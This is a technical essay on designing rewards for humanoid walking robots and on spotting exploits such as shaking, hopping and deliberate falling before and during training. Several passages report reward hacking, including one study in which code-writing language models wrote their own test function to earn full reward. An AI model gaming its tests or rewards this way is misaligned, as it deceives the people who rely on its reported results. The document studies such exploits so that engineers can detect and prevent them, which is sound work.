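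According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), potential-based terms are the only additions that preserve the best policies under arbitrary dynamics, even when the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about the dynamics. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, adds that the 1999 proof of this converse also needed a completeness assumption about the dynamics. An engineer has only one robot and one simulator, where a term that is not potential-based may still preserve the best policy, though without a guarantee. In the constructed example, a jitter bonus of 0.01 is not potential-based, yet it changes neither the best policy nor the ranking of the early attempt and shaking.

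A term can also fail the loop test without being a problem. Each stride is a loop because it returns the joints to their starting positions, and the tracking term has to reward every stride. The terms to worry about are those that reward loops that leave the robot where it was, such as a jitter bonus, a reward for good posture, or an air-time reward for a foot that stays up.

### What a fall costs

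If each step carries a net penalty of c and a fall carries a penalty of K, a robot that never falls incurs a total penalty of 100c at a discount factor of 0.99, and one that falls immediately incurs K. Falling is better whenever K is less than 100c, and falling sooner is better still because each step before the fall adds to the total penalty. With a net penalty of 0.5 per step, the fall penalty must therefore exceed 50 to make staying up the better option. Early in training, when robots flail and track the command poorly, the penalties can easily exceed the rewards, even if a finished walk would earn much more reward than penalty.

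*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) mapped this effect for an inverted pendulum, a pole the controller must balance upright. Ending the episode when the pole tilted too far removed one bad solution, in which the pole hangs down. But when the controller was minimising costs, the cutoff created another bad solution, in which the policy drove the pole to the cutoff to end the episode and avoid further costs. Adding a bonus for every step survived removed this second solution, as did replacing the costs with rewards that are never negative. The paper favours non-negative rewards because they don't require tuning the size of a survival bonus, though it found that they can slow learning.

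Non-negative rewards bring back the opposite problem, because a robot can then collect reward by doing nothing. If the constructed example keeps its tracking rewards, drops the jitter bonus, and adds the 1.15 that *SSR* gives for perfect posture, walking receives 2.11 per time step and standing receives 1.17. If the walk has a probability p of falling at each step, its discounted value is 2.11/(1 − 0.99(1 − p)). This drops below the value of standing once p exceeds about 0.008, or one fall every 120 steps or so (2.5 seconds of walking). Without the posture reward, walking would be the better choice even if half of all steps ended in a fall. The *Light-Loco-Parkour* policy, which was rewarded for tracking and an upright torso, stopped in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling.

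One team in *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), a collection of solutions to a simulated walking challenge, added only penalties to its reward, because in trials with positive terms the agents pursued what the team called "fake rewards". Its agents tended to stand still, so the team multiplied the penalty for not moving by eight, which made the total reward for standing slightly negative. One of the useful additions was a penalty for not bending the knees, whereas elsewhere the knee-bending bonus had failed to teach agents to bend them.

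A bonus for bent knees and an equal penalty for straight ones differ by the same constant at every step. That constant cannot change which of two policies scores higher if neither ever falls. It changes only how much reward the robot loses by falling, and so how attractive it is to survive without walking. This is one reason the choice between a bonus and a penalty might matter, although the two projects differed in other ways, so their results do not isolate its effect.

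Discounting also affects when a policy incurs penalties. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, the robot received penalties throughout the episode, with larger ones while it walked, and its main reward at the end. The policy learned to wait and then run to the target at the last moment, because later penalties are discounted more.

Clipping the total reward at zero, as Wang and colleagues do, stops deliberate falling because no step can then have a negative reward. The training framework documented in LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* does this by default. However, once the total reaches zero, further penalties have no effect, and this matters most early in training. An attempt at 0.3 m/s with a tracking reward of 0.141 and penalties of 0.3 has a total of −0.159, which clipping raises to zero. Doubling the penalties would still give zero, and a slightly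 smoother attempt would earn no more. Standing still earns 0.018, so the learner does better by not walking.

Clipping also rewards a robot for concentrating its penalties in a few steps. Suppose a robot earns 1 on one step and −3 on the next, perhaps because it jerks every joint at once and then coasts. Its average reward is −1 before clipping and 0.5 after negative rewards are clipped to zero. A smooth gait that earns 0.4 at every step would score lower. This example follows from the formula and is not a recorded case.

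*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) addresses a closely related fault. Its training method scales down the whole reward as the robot violates a safety constraint. At a full violation the penalties vanish too, so the robot has no reason to prefer a small waste of power to an enormous one. The method therefore replaces each penalty with a bounded reward, exp(−ψ/μ), where ψ is the quantity to keep small and μ is a constant. A robot that stands still uses little power and makes no abrupt movements, so it collects nearly all of such a reward. The designer then has to ensure that walking earns enough reward to make up the difference.

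### Flat terms and missing terms

The tracking term can lose to much smaller incentives than a jitter bonus. Bora considers a robot with a command to stand still and writes its reward at drift speed v as

f(v) = exp(−v²/σ²) + g(v)

where σ is the width of the tracking term and g collects everything else that changes with drift. Stepping slightly forward may be easier to balance than standing, for instance, in which case g rises at v = 0. The exponential has a slope of zero there, so the slope of f equals the slope of g. It is positive, and the robot gains by drifting. Bora's cure is to subtract λ|v|, a cost proportional to speed. The slope just to the right of zero becomes g′(0) − λ, which is negative whenever λ exceeds g′(0), and standing still becomes a local optimum.

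The proof guarantees some drift, but the amount depends on the incentive. A small drift is about g′(0)σ²/2 if the tracking term has a weight of 1 and g rises steadily. With σ = 0.5, an incentive of 0.1 per m/s produces a drift of about 1 cm/s, which few people would notice. A drift of 0.2 m/s requires a much stronger incentive, nearly 1.4 per m/s. In Bora's run, adding the proportional penalty with a weight of 1.5, only when the command was zero, reduced the drift to 0.01–0.04 m/s.

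Bora's other result concerns a joint that appears in no reward term. If the rest of the reward pushes the joint in the same direction over its whole range, the joint stops only at its mechanical limit. Subtracting μ(q − q₀)², where q is the joint's angle and q₀ its neutral position, creates an opposing slope of 2μ(q − q₀). If the push at the upper limit is less than 2μ times the distance from neutral to the limit, the reward rises as the joint moves back from the limit, so the optimum lies inside the range.

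Bora removed the waist penalty for training on rough ground because the settings came from a robot that turns at the hips. The waist then stayed at its 45° limit for every step, yet the policy earned a higher reward than the corrected one (27.4 compared with 25.7) and fell in fewer episodes (2.8% compared with 5.3%). In the final version, the policy receives a target angle for the waist and earns a reward for matching it.

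The reward totals are a weak comparison because the corrected policy trained with an extra term. The fall rates are stronger evidence, and they suggest that the twisted posture helped the robot balance. As with Digit's hop, whether the posture counts as an exploit depends on the task measure. An engineer who wants the waist free for turning or carrying would have to include that in the measure. The size of the drift and the change in the fall rate might depend on Bora's single training seed, but the proofs do not.

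### What the training procedure adds

In the constructed example, the early attempt and shaking differ mainly after one second, when the attempt ends in a fall. PPO rarely collects a full second of continuous experience before an update. Rudin and colleagues updated their policy every 24 steps, or 0.48 seconds, and estimated advantages by combining the rewards in that window with the critic's predictions. Under their settings, the weight of later evidence shrinks by a factor of 0.94 per step, so even in a longer window, a fall 50 steps away would count for less than 5%. The rest of the estimate has to come from the critic. They found that learning suffered with fewer than 25 steps, which is just above the 24 they used.

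A short window can favour walking over the exploit. Before the fall, the early walking attempt earns more per step than shaking when the jitter weight is below 0.20. Between 0.044 and 0.20, shaking is the better choice only because of the fall, so walking keeps the advantage until the critic learns to predict falls. Above 0.20, shaking also earns more within the window, so predicting the fall better won't make walking preferable. Short windows do more harm when the useful motion lowers reward at first and raises it later, as lifting a leg often does.

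Large batches make small differences in reward easier to find. With 4,096 parallel environments, a motion that one robot in a thousand finds by chance appears about four times in every iteration. Averaging over about 98,000 samples also removes much of the noise that would hide a bonus of a few hundredths per step. Rudin and colleagues got higher total rewards from larger batches, as one would expect if the search were more effective. They did not count exploits, so any link between batch size and exploits is an inference.

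Changing the algorithm can change the gait even when the reward stays the same. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained the Unitree G1 with a reward that engineers had tuned for PPO. PPO produced a natural walk. FastTD3, which reuses old experience and updates on batches of 32,768 samples, produced arm movements too abrupt for use on a real robot. Stronger penalties gave FastTD3 a smooth gait, but with the same penalties PPO trained slowly and produced a walk that was too slow. Seo and colleagues suspect that existing rewards suit PPO because people tuned them with PPO. A reward that worked with one algorithm may therefore be unsafe with another.

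Later comparisons provide only limited evidence. *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026) also found different gaits under one objective. TD3 and SAC, two algorithms that reuse old experience, produced dynamic sprints of about 100 metres in ten seconds, while PPO took shorter strides and covered about 60 metres. PPO also scored worse on the objective, so its gait may reflect a less successful search. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) trained a Unitree H1 to imitate 13 recorded motions, with 65 runs for each algorithm. PPO reached a return of about 1,530, SAC 1,260 and TD3 1,080, but episodes lasted about equally long for all three, at 900 to 925 steps out of 1,000. The study did not compare gaits, but it shows that robots that stay upright for similar lengths of time can differ greatly in how well they do their task.

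In *MPC-Injection*, Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026) provide the clearest evidence that reward alone does not determine the gait. They trained a simulated two-legged walker, confined to a plane, on a reward that depended only on its speed. With SAC, the walker learned to scoot along with its torso dragging on the ground. They then filled a quarter of the stored experience with steps from a conventional controller that walked upright, scored by the same reward. All five runs with SAC and all five with TD3 learned an upright gait, with a similar return. The added data determined which of two similarly rewarded gaits the search found, much as exploration noise did for Digit's hop.

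Xing and colleagues repeated the test on the Go2, a four-legged robot, with a reward for tracking speed and moving forward. Without the added controller data, the robot learned to vibrate its legs and landed its feet irregularly. With the data, it trotted in all five runs, but when controller data made up half or more of the stored experience, the walker no longer learned a regular gait. The reward included no bonus for joint motion, so a vibrating gait is not by itself evidence of a jitter bonus or any other faulty shaping term.

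Better search should matter most when the exploit earns more reward than the walk. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which Bora cites on this point, found that more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more, sometimes with an abrupt change in behaviour. The constructed example shows how a smooth reward can produce a sudden change. When the jitter weight rises from 1.5 to 1.6, the highest-reward behaviour switches from the finished walk to shaking, although the reward for each barely changes.

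## Predicting before training which term will be exploited

An engineer can find many such exploits before the main training run by using a list of the reward terms, a few hand-written behaviours and perhaps an hour of short training runs. The quickest steps come first because their results show what to test in the slower ones.

### What each term pays

The first step is to write down the maximum reward each term can give in one step and the easiest motion that achieves it. The table does this for the constructed jitter bonus at a weight of 0.1 and for terms from several published rewards, so the rows do not add up to one robot's reward.

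| Term and weight | Most it pays per step | Easiest motion that earns it | What a robot earns from it on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking, 1.0 | 1.0 | Anything that moves at the commanded velocity, including a hop or a slide | 0.018 under a command of 1 m/s |
| Jitter bonus, 0.1 | 0.1 | Shaking the joints | 0.1 |
| Upright, steady torso at the right height, 1.15 in total | 1.15 | Standing still | 1.15 |
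| Exactly one foot on the ground, 0.1 | 0.1 | Standing on one leg | 0.1 |
| Survival, 0.025 | 0.025 | Standing still | 0.025 |
| Penalties on torque and action change | 0 | Standing still, or falling if that ends the episode | Slightly below 0 |

The last column shows the second step, the loop test, which checks whether the term still gives a reward when the robot repeats a motion that brings it back to where it started. A positive entry is a reason for suspicion, but a walking robot may receive the same amount, so the important quantity is how much more the term gives on the spot than during a walk. For the jitter bonus, the difference is 0.06 per step. This is small next to a tracking reward of 1.0, but a robot early in training that walks at 0.3 m/s receives only 0.123 more from tracking than one that goes nowhere, and the bonus cancels about half of that.

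Some terms have no obvious maximum. A bonus on the sum of squared joint speeds keeps growing until the motors reach their limits, so the calculation has to include those limits. Twelve joints at 10 radians per second give a sum of 1,200, so a weight of just 0.001 would add 1.2 per step, more than the reward for perfect tracking. Terms awarded only at certain moments need to be averaged over all steps. If one foot or the other lands every 0.6 seconds, a reward of 0.2 at each landing averages less than 0.007 per step at 50 steps a second.

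A term that fails the loop test can still be safe if a penalty outweighs the reward from the loop. The *Booster Gym* reward subtracts the squared change in the policy's output, with a weight of 1.0. A joint that alternates at every step between outputs of +0.2 and −0.2 loses 0.16 per step, which is more than the jitter bonus adds. But a slower shake loses much less, so the engineer has to repeat the test at several frequencies before ruling out the term as a risk.

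It also helps to mark which terms measure task performance and which only guide learning. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found guidance terms in at least 13 of 19 publications on learned driving. Of those 13, it examined eight closely, and none explicitly separated the guidance from the reward for driving well. Without that separation, it is hard to tell whether a high reward reflects good performance on the task.

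### Scripted policies and a reference walk

The third step is to run complete behaviours through the simulator and rank them by discounted return. A scripted policy needs only a few lines of code. Sending zeros holds the default pose, alternating outputs shake the joints, and bending and straightening both legs together gives a crude hop. A walk is much harder to script because the humanoid usually falls over without feedback, so an older policy or the manufacturer's controller is a better source for the reference walk.

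For the constructed reward at w = 0.1, the fall takes half a second, and the hop moves as fast as the walk but earns 70% of the full bonus.

| Behaviour | Reward per step | Lasts | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling over | 0.018 | 25 steps | 0.4 |
| Standing | 0.018 | Indefinitely | 1.8 |
| Stumbling attempt at 0.3 m/s | 0.181 | 50 steps | 7.1 |
| Shaking | 0.118 | Indefinitely | 11.8 |
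| Walking at 0.9 m/s | 1.001 | Indefinitely | 100.1 |
| Hopping at 0.9 m/s | 1.031 | Indefinitely | 103.1 |

The ranking predicts two exploits. Shaking scores higher than the stumbling attempt, so training may settle on it early. Hopping scores higher than the finished walk, so training may end with hopping even if it gets past shaking.

The late prediction is the weaker one. Hopping leads by only 3%, and a walk at 0.95 m/s would return 103.0 and nearly close the gap, so a poor reference walk can cause a false alarm. PPO might also stay with a walk it has already found if the gaits between walking and hopping earn less than either. Lowering the weight wouldn't reverse the order, though, because at equal speeds the hop earns 0.3w more per step than the walk for any positive weight w.

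The table omits sliding because its speed depends on the simulator's friction and contact model. If the trembling body collected the full bonus, its return would be 24.1 at 0.3 m/s and 106.1 at 0.9 m/s, and it would exceed the walk's return above about 0.84 m/s. The speed it actually reaches can only be found by running the simulator. Thousands of parallel environments make this search quick, since each can test a different amplitude and frequency of shaking.

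The scripts should run with the same starting states, episode endings and discount factor as the training run, and under both slow and fast commands. Recording every term separately at every step lets the engineer recompute the ranking for new weights without rerunning the simulator, even if the code clips the total reward at zero.

Tests with hand-written policies have already shown that one humanoid reward does not require walking. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared systems that use language models to write rewards, and tested some of them on HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but the only raters, two of the paper's authors, judged all nine unnatural. To find out whether the training was to blame, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One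 hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward. That result doesn't depend on the raters' judgment, and no learning algorithm was involved, so the fault had to lie in the reward.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* made the same comparison for cars. It used nine published reward functions to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return. Parking and crashing are similar to standing and falling, and the researchers needed only arithmetic to compare them.

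They also calculated how much risk each reward tolerates. For a bad outcome A, a safe one B and a good one C, with returns G, the probability p of success at which the gamble is worth the same as safety satisfies

G(B) = p·G(C) + (1 − p)·G(A)

None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the paper's rough estimate for a drunk American teenager. For the constructed robot, B is shaking, C is the finished walk and A is the stumbling attempt. This makes p about 0.05, so shaking is the better choice until about one attempt in twenty turns into a full walk. An untrained policy succeeds far less often than that, but a policy copied from a similar robot might succeed often enough.

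### Which behaviours to compare

Why should shaking matter at all when walking returns eight times as much? Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, give a reason that fits the constructed example well. They trained robot arms on rewards that AI models assigned from camera images. If training can move only a little from the initial policy, the frequency of an outcome c at first changes in proportion to

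E[r | c] − E[r]

which is the average reward of that outcome minus the average over everything the policy does. An outcome can therefore become more common without being the best one available. It only has to beat what it replaces.

In one task the arm had to open the middle of several drawers. In rollouts of the initial policy, opening the wrong drawer scored 0.61 on average, slightly less than the 0.64 for success but far above the overall average of 0.32. Training made both outcomes more common, and wrong-drawer failures rose from 14% to 25% of attempts. In a stacking task the policy chose blocks by position, so stacking the wrong block came at the expense of stacking the right one. The fair comparison there was between the scores for those two outcomes, and it correctly identified the only one of three arrangements in which training would make the error more common, where it rose from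 20% to 69%.

Luo and colleagues' rule held in all nine studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. The check took between 120 and 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. This is good evidence, but their robot arms could already do the drawer task about one time in five or six. A new humanoid policy does little except fall, so scripts supply the other behaviours to score. If most early rollouts return about 7.1 and a few shaking ones return 11.8, the rule predicts that shaking will spread, regardless of what a finished walk would return.

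Another check is to ask a person to rank the same rollouts and measure how closely that ranking agrees with the reward's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rank correlation for this that runs from −1 to 1 and allows for ties. Suppose the engineer ranks the rollouts, from best to worst, as walk, hop, stumble, standing, shaking and falling. The constructed reward orders 12 of the 15 pairs the same way and reverses 3, so the score is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. Without the jitter bonus, two pairs are tied and none is reversed, so the score rises to 0.93.

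The score helps in choosing between candidate rewards. In a study with 11 practitioners on a small test problem, it raised by 41% the rate at which they picked a reward that produced a good policy. For diagnosis, though, the three reversed pairs are more useful than the score of 0.6. The rollouts must start from the same distribution of states. Otherwise a potential-based term, which is harmless in training, can change the order because some rollouts began at a higher potential.

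### Whether the robot can do the intended motion

The ranking assumes that the robot can perform the intended motion. If it can't, an exploit will score highest however the weights are adjusted.

Bora had this problem with a simulated humanoid that was supposed to lift one leg. The hand-written reference motion respected every joint limit, but in the lifted pose the robot's centre of mass was 0.21 m to the side of its standing foot. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration. Each change moved the term it targeted, but none got the trained policy to stand on one leg once the exploration noise was off.

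The reward function favoured staying close to the reference and heavily penalised falling. Matching the reference exactly made the robot fall, so the best available policy was the closest motion that kept it upright. Such a reward doesn't guarantee that this motion has the same foot contacts as the reference, because a robot can match most of the joint angles while keeping both soles on the floor.

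Bora's remedy is to check the motion in two stages before working on the reward. The first stage computes the centre of mass at each key pose and checks whether it lies over the supporting foot. The second plays the motion open-loop, sending the planned joint targets without correction from a policy, and checks whether the feet touch and leave the ground in the intended order for at least part of the motion.

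In this case, tilting the supporting leg sideways moved the centre of mass by about 0.0095 m per degree, so the motion needed about 22 degrees of tilt, within the joint's limit of 27. With 20 degrees, the remaining offset was 0.02 m, and the corrected motion kept the foot off the ground throughout without any learned correction. A policy that had to learn the tilt from the reward had reached only 1 to 3 degrees.

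The static test in the first stage suits slow motions and held poses. During a brisk walk, the centre of mass can briefly lie outside the supporting foot because the body is already moving towards its next step, so a motion that fails the test may still work as a dynamic gait. The open-loop run is more relevant to dynamic gaits, but only a success is conclusive, because a humanoid with a sound gait may also fall without feedback.

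The same run can test a threshold in the curriculum. Bora had required the foot to be in the air for half of the swing, but in the reference motion at half size it was in the air for only about 30%, so a policy that copied the reference perfectly would have failed.

### Training on one term at a time

Scripts cover only the behaviours that somebody thought of, and hardly anyone would have thought of the humanoid's hip-slide. Dharna and colleagues also describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders learned to run away forever. The researchers fixed this by enclosing the playground, but the seekers later found a different exploit. They learned to ride on top of boxes, because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground.

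The ranking above has a gap of this kind too. If the jitter bonus includes the arms, a robot could collect the full bonus by shaking its arms while walking at 0.9 m/s, for a return of 106.1, which is higher than the hop's. This gait would satisfy a task measure based on distance, alternating feet and falls, so it would count as an ugly gait rather than an exploit. However, it could make the prediction of a late hop wrong.

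The fourth step therefore lets the learning algorithm choose the motion. For each suspect term, the engineer briefly trains a policy on that term alone, or on the full reward with the term at ten times its weight, and watches the result. When trained on the term alone, the algorithm searches for the easiest way to collect it, while training on the reweighted full reward shows how the term interacts with walking.

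Multiplying the jitter weight in the constructed reward by ten gives returns of 21.4 for the stumbling attempt, 101.8 for shaking, 136.1 for the walk and 166.1 for the hop. The hop's lead over the walk grows from 3 to 30, so a short run is more likely to reveal it. Shaking's early advantage also becomes much larger.

Penalties need the second method, because a policy trained on a penalty alone learns to fall, or learns nothing if the total reward is clipped at zero.

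Testing ten terms at five minutes each takes less than an hour on hardware that can train a complete walk in half an hour, and the runs can be done in parallel on several GPUs. Recorded results suggest that the method would find real faults. Digit's hop appeared in a run with only three reward components, and the permanent knee bend appeared in runs with a heavily weighted bonus.

An exploit that appears at ten times the weight may not appear at the intended weight, so the engineer should add the new motion to the list of scripts, calculate its return under the original reward, and see where it ranks. A run that finds no exploit is weaker evidence than one that does, since five minutes may be too short for a difficult exploit to appear. Repeating the run with another random seed helps. It would also help to search for varied gaits, as in the search that found the hip-slide, and score each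 one under the candidate reward.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for exploits of learned rewards in language models. One model is trained to exploit the reward while a second network learns to recognise the exploits.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Mathematical distances between reward functions look like a shortcut because they require no training. The best known is Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced mainly to evaluate learned rewards.

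EPIC first removes potential-based shaping, so that two rewards that differ only in this harmless way look the same. For a step from state s to s′ with action a, it replaces the reward R by

R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

where m(x) is the average reward for a step from state x when the action and the next state are drawn at random from chosen distributions, and M is the average of m over random states. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards over a sample of steps, and turns it into a distance:

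D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that always rise and fall together and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the distance.

Tracking and joint-motion terms depend only on the robot's new state, so m is the same for every state and the first stage only subtracts a constant. This makes it easy to calculate the EPIC distance between the constructed reward with and without the jitter bonus. Suppose the sample contains a lot of walking, and the tracking reward and the unweighted joint motion are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. At w = 0.1, the bonus has a standard deviation of only 0.03, so ρ is 0.995 and the distance is 0.05. The two rewards are almost identical by this measure, but the one with the bonus ranks shaking above an early attempt at walking.

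Now suppose the sample comes from random actions, so the robot rarely moves at the commanded speed and the tracking reward has a standard deviation of 0.02. The same two rewards are then 0.47 apart. Both distances are correct for their samples, but the engineer can't tell in advance which sample resembles the states that training will reach.

Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the danger with a reward they designed to fool such methods. A simulated point had to get around a wall to reach a goal. The misleading reward was higher at a second spot on the far side of the wall, away from the route, and was otherwise correct. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 in a sample of random actions and 0.00005 in a sample from an expert, but a policy trained on it did terribly. A mixture of expert and random behaviour reached the area where the two rewards differed often enough to raise the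 distance to 0.397. For walking, a comparable sample would have to combine reference walks with scripted exploits, and it would still miss any exploit that nobody had scripted.

There is a theorem that limits the damage. For finite sets of states and actions, the loss from optimising the wrong reward is at most

16K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the reward and K grows when the sample under-represents the states that the best policies visit. In the constructed example, with γ = 0.99, D = 0.05, a reward size of 0.3 and the smallest possible K of 1, the bound is about 24, when a finished walk is worth about 100. A realistic K would make it far larger. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is sound, meaning that a small distance does not by itself guarantee a small loss in the worst case. The two results are compatible because Gleave and colleagues' bound also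 depends on K and the size of the reward.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different weakness in EPIC, which pairs states at random and so may evaluate the reward for a step in which a robot jumps instantly from one pose to another. A learned reward can be meaningless for such a step. The paper's distance, DARD, uses a model of the robot's physics to choose next states that are at least close to possible.

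DARD and EPIC both measure the distance between a learned reward and the true one. On a simulated two-joint arm, DARD ranked two learned rewards correctly and EPIC did not. The policy trained on the better reward earned 82.3, and the policy trained on the worse one earned 32.8. With samples from random actions, EPIC gave distances of 0.182 for the better reward and 0.165 for the worse, while DARD gave 0.050 and 0.064.

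This advantage largely disappears for a hand-written walking reward, because its formulas give sensible values even for impossible steps. Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD is poorly suited to robots with short time steps and smooth rewards, because neighbouring steps then earn almost the same reward and small errors dominate the comparison. For the arm, they increased the number of simulation steps between states from two to five. A walking policy that runs at 50 or 100 steps a second with an exponential tracking term has both short time steps and a smooth reward.

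These distances can help confirm that two candidate walking rewards are equivalent, for instance after someone rewrites the code or adds a term that is supposed to be potential-based. A large distance shows that the rewards differ on the sampled steps, but not which one is better. Judging that would require a true reward to compare against, and an engineer who had one could train on it or use it as the task measure.

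### Predicting when an exploit takes over

The steps so far suggest which exploit to expect, but not when it will appear. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the onset of exploits in language models that write code. They defined onset as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts show an exploit. In one setting, the instructions mentioned a test function without showing it, and the model could earn full reward by writing its own.

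Deng and colleagues' simulator tracks three probabilities for each programming problem, for a correct solution, an exploit and anything else, without running the language model. At each simulated training step, it draws outcomes from these probabilities and then adjusts the probabilities, including those of problems that were not in the batch. Deng and colleagues fitted the adjustment rules to complete records of earlier training runs. Repeating the simulation with different random draws gives a range of onset times for a new set-up.

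The study used 325 runs under 33 combinations of settings, which took about 9,000 GPU hours. The main test fitted the simulator to ten runs of a small model, then predicted eight set-ups of a model roughly seven times larger and compared each prediction with ten real runs. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted order of the eight set-ups had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real order. Using five real runs of each set-up to predict the others was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

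One of the eight set-ups has an error of exactly zero under both methods. This would happen if none of its runs reached the onset, because such runs count as having their onset at the last step. The average error across the other seven is 12.9%, still well below that of the real runs.

The most relevant finding for robotics is that the initial rate of exploits did not determine the onset. Some models that exploited the tests more often before training took longer to reach the halfway point. An engineer who sees no shaking in the first few rollouts therefore can't assume that shaking will stay rare. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem also affected the onset, and more attempts could make it earlier. This supports the suspicion that more parallel environments would help a walking policy find exploits sooner.

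Applying the method to walking would first require a reliable automatic way to label behavior as walking, a known exploit of a particular type, or something else. Any exploit without its own label would be counted as "something else." The simulator would also have to handle an untrained policy. The language models could already solve some of the problems, but an untrained humanoid may neither walk nor shake, which leaves no initial rates to measure.

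A harder requirement is to predict what happens when the weight of one reward term changes, which is what the engineer of a walking robot wants to know. Deng and colleagues changed many training settings but kept the same reward formula, with a large reward for passing the tests. A convincing test would fit the simulator to runs at some weights, predict the onset of the exploit at other weights before training, and then compare each prediction with several real runs.

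The prediction would also have to justify the compute it uses. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU hours and a single run of the larger model took about 49, so the simulator saved compute once it replaced three of the larger runs. A humanoid can learn to walk in 15 minutes on one GPU, so five real runs take little more than an hour, and their rollouts may contain exploits that nobody had thought to label.

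## Checking the reward term by term while training runs

The simulator computes every reward term at every step, so logging the terms separately adds almost no overhead. In the constructed example, the shaking is visible in the separate terms well before the total reward looks worrying. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a language-model run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell. Verma advises looking at the reward's components first when the reward rises and the evaluation worsens.

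### What to log

At every iteration, the training code should record four numbers for each term:

- its sum per episode;
- its average per step survived;
- its share of the positive reward, meaning its weighted average divided by the total for all terms that add reward;
- its spread over the parallel robots, for instance the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

The plot of the reward terms should also show the task measure on the same time axis. Each term's share should be calculated from the positive terms only, because subtracting penalties can bring the total close to zero and make the share meaningless. If penalties cut a reward of 0.118 to 0.01, a bonus of 0.1 would have a share of 1,000%. If the code clips negative totals to zero, it should log how often it does so.

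Some older reward functions return only the total. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system for explaining trained controllers, prompts a language model to rewrite such a function so that it returns each component. An engineer who tries this should check on stored rollouts that the new components add up to the old total.

Logging each reward term as a sum per completed episode underrepresents behaviour that occurs in long episodes. In Rudin and colleagues' set-up, each update uses about half a second of experience per robot, but an episode can last 20 seconds and so span about 40 updates. Suppose half the robots fall after 50 steps and the other half shake for the full 1,000. A falling robot finishes 20 episodes in the time a shaking one finishes its first, so only 1 in 21 completed episodes (about 5%) contains shaking, even though half the robots are doing it. Averaging each term over the steps in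 the current batch avoids this bias.

The task measure can also be misleading. Bora's measure of foot height was 61–69% of its target during training, but the same policy never lifted the foot when run without exploration noise. The noise at the ankle was large enough to tip the foot onto its toe. It would be more reliable to take the measure from a few hundred robots that act without noise and whose data isn't used for training.

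### What shaking looks like in the log

The table gives the figures for the constructed reward with a jitter bonus of weight 0.1, a commanded speed of 1 m/s and episodes of up to 1,500 steps (30 seconds). The sums are undiscounted.

| Behaviour | Steps survived | Reward per step | Reward per episode | Tracking per episode | Bonus's share of positive reward | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
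| Stumbling at 0.3 m/s | 50 | 0.181 | 9 | 7 | 22% | 0.3 m |
| Shaking | 1,500 | 0.118 | 177 | 27 | 85% | 0 m |
| Walking at 0.9 m/s | 1,500 | 1.001 | 1,501 | 1,441 | 4% | 27 m |
| Hopping at 0.9 m/s | 1,500 | 1.031 | 1,546 | 1,441 | 7% | 27 m |

When a policy goes from stumbling to shaking, its reward per episode rises twentyfold and its episodes become 30 times longer, which looks like progress. Even the tracking term's sum per episode nearly quadruples, because the robot collects a small tracking reward for 1,500 steps instead of a larger one for 50. But the term's average per step falls from 0.141 to 0.018. The sums are still needed, because a robot that dives forward at the commanded speed and immediately falls also tracks well per step.

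The bonus's share starts at 22% and rises to 85% if shaking takes over, or falls to 4% if walking does. The difference appears early, while half the robots are still stumbling. At that point the share is 47% if the other half are shaking and 7% if they are walking.

The average share is much less useful once most robots walk. If a quarter of them shake and the rest walk, the average share is only 7%, which looks harmless, but the distribution across robots shows two groups, one at 85% and one at 4%. Slow commands also make shaking harder to detect. At a command of 0.15 m/s, a robot that shakes on the spot still earns most of the tracking reward, so the bonus makes up only 10% of its positive reward. The log should therefore group robots by commanded speed.

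Averages over joints hide faults in the same way. In a leg-lifting task, Bora logged an average joint error of 0.06–0.07 radians, well under the 0.25 limit at which the curriculum would have stopped increasing the difficulty. But the lifting hip missed its target by about 1 radian. An error that large in one of ten joints, lasting for 30% of the motion, adds only 0.03 radians to the average. Logging the largest joint error as well as the mean would have exposed the fault.

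Each term's share of the reward does little to identify a hop, because the shares for hopping and walking differ by three percentage points. Only a task measure that counts alternating steps separates the two. Per-term logs also can't show a fault in something the reward leaves out, such as Bora's waist joint being stuck at its limit.

### Alarms

A traditional walking reward has 20 or more terms, too many for someone to watch every curve, so the training code should flag problems automatically. The most useful rule is to flag a shaping term whose share of the reward keeps rising while the task measure stays flat. A useful shaping term should help the robot learn the task, so its share should shrink as the tracking term grows. A share that grows without progress on the task suggests that the robot has found a way to collect the term without walking.

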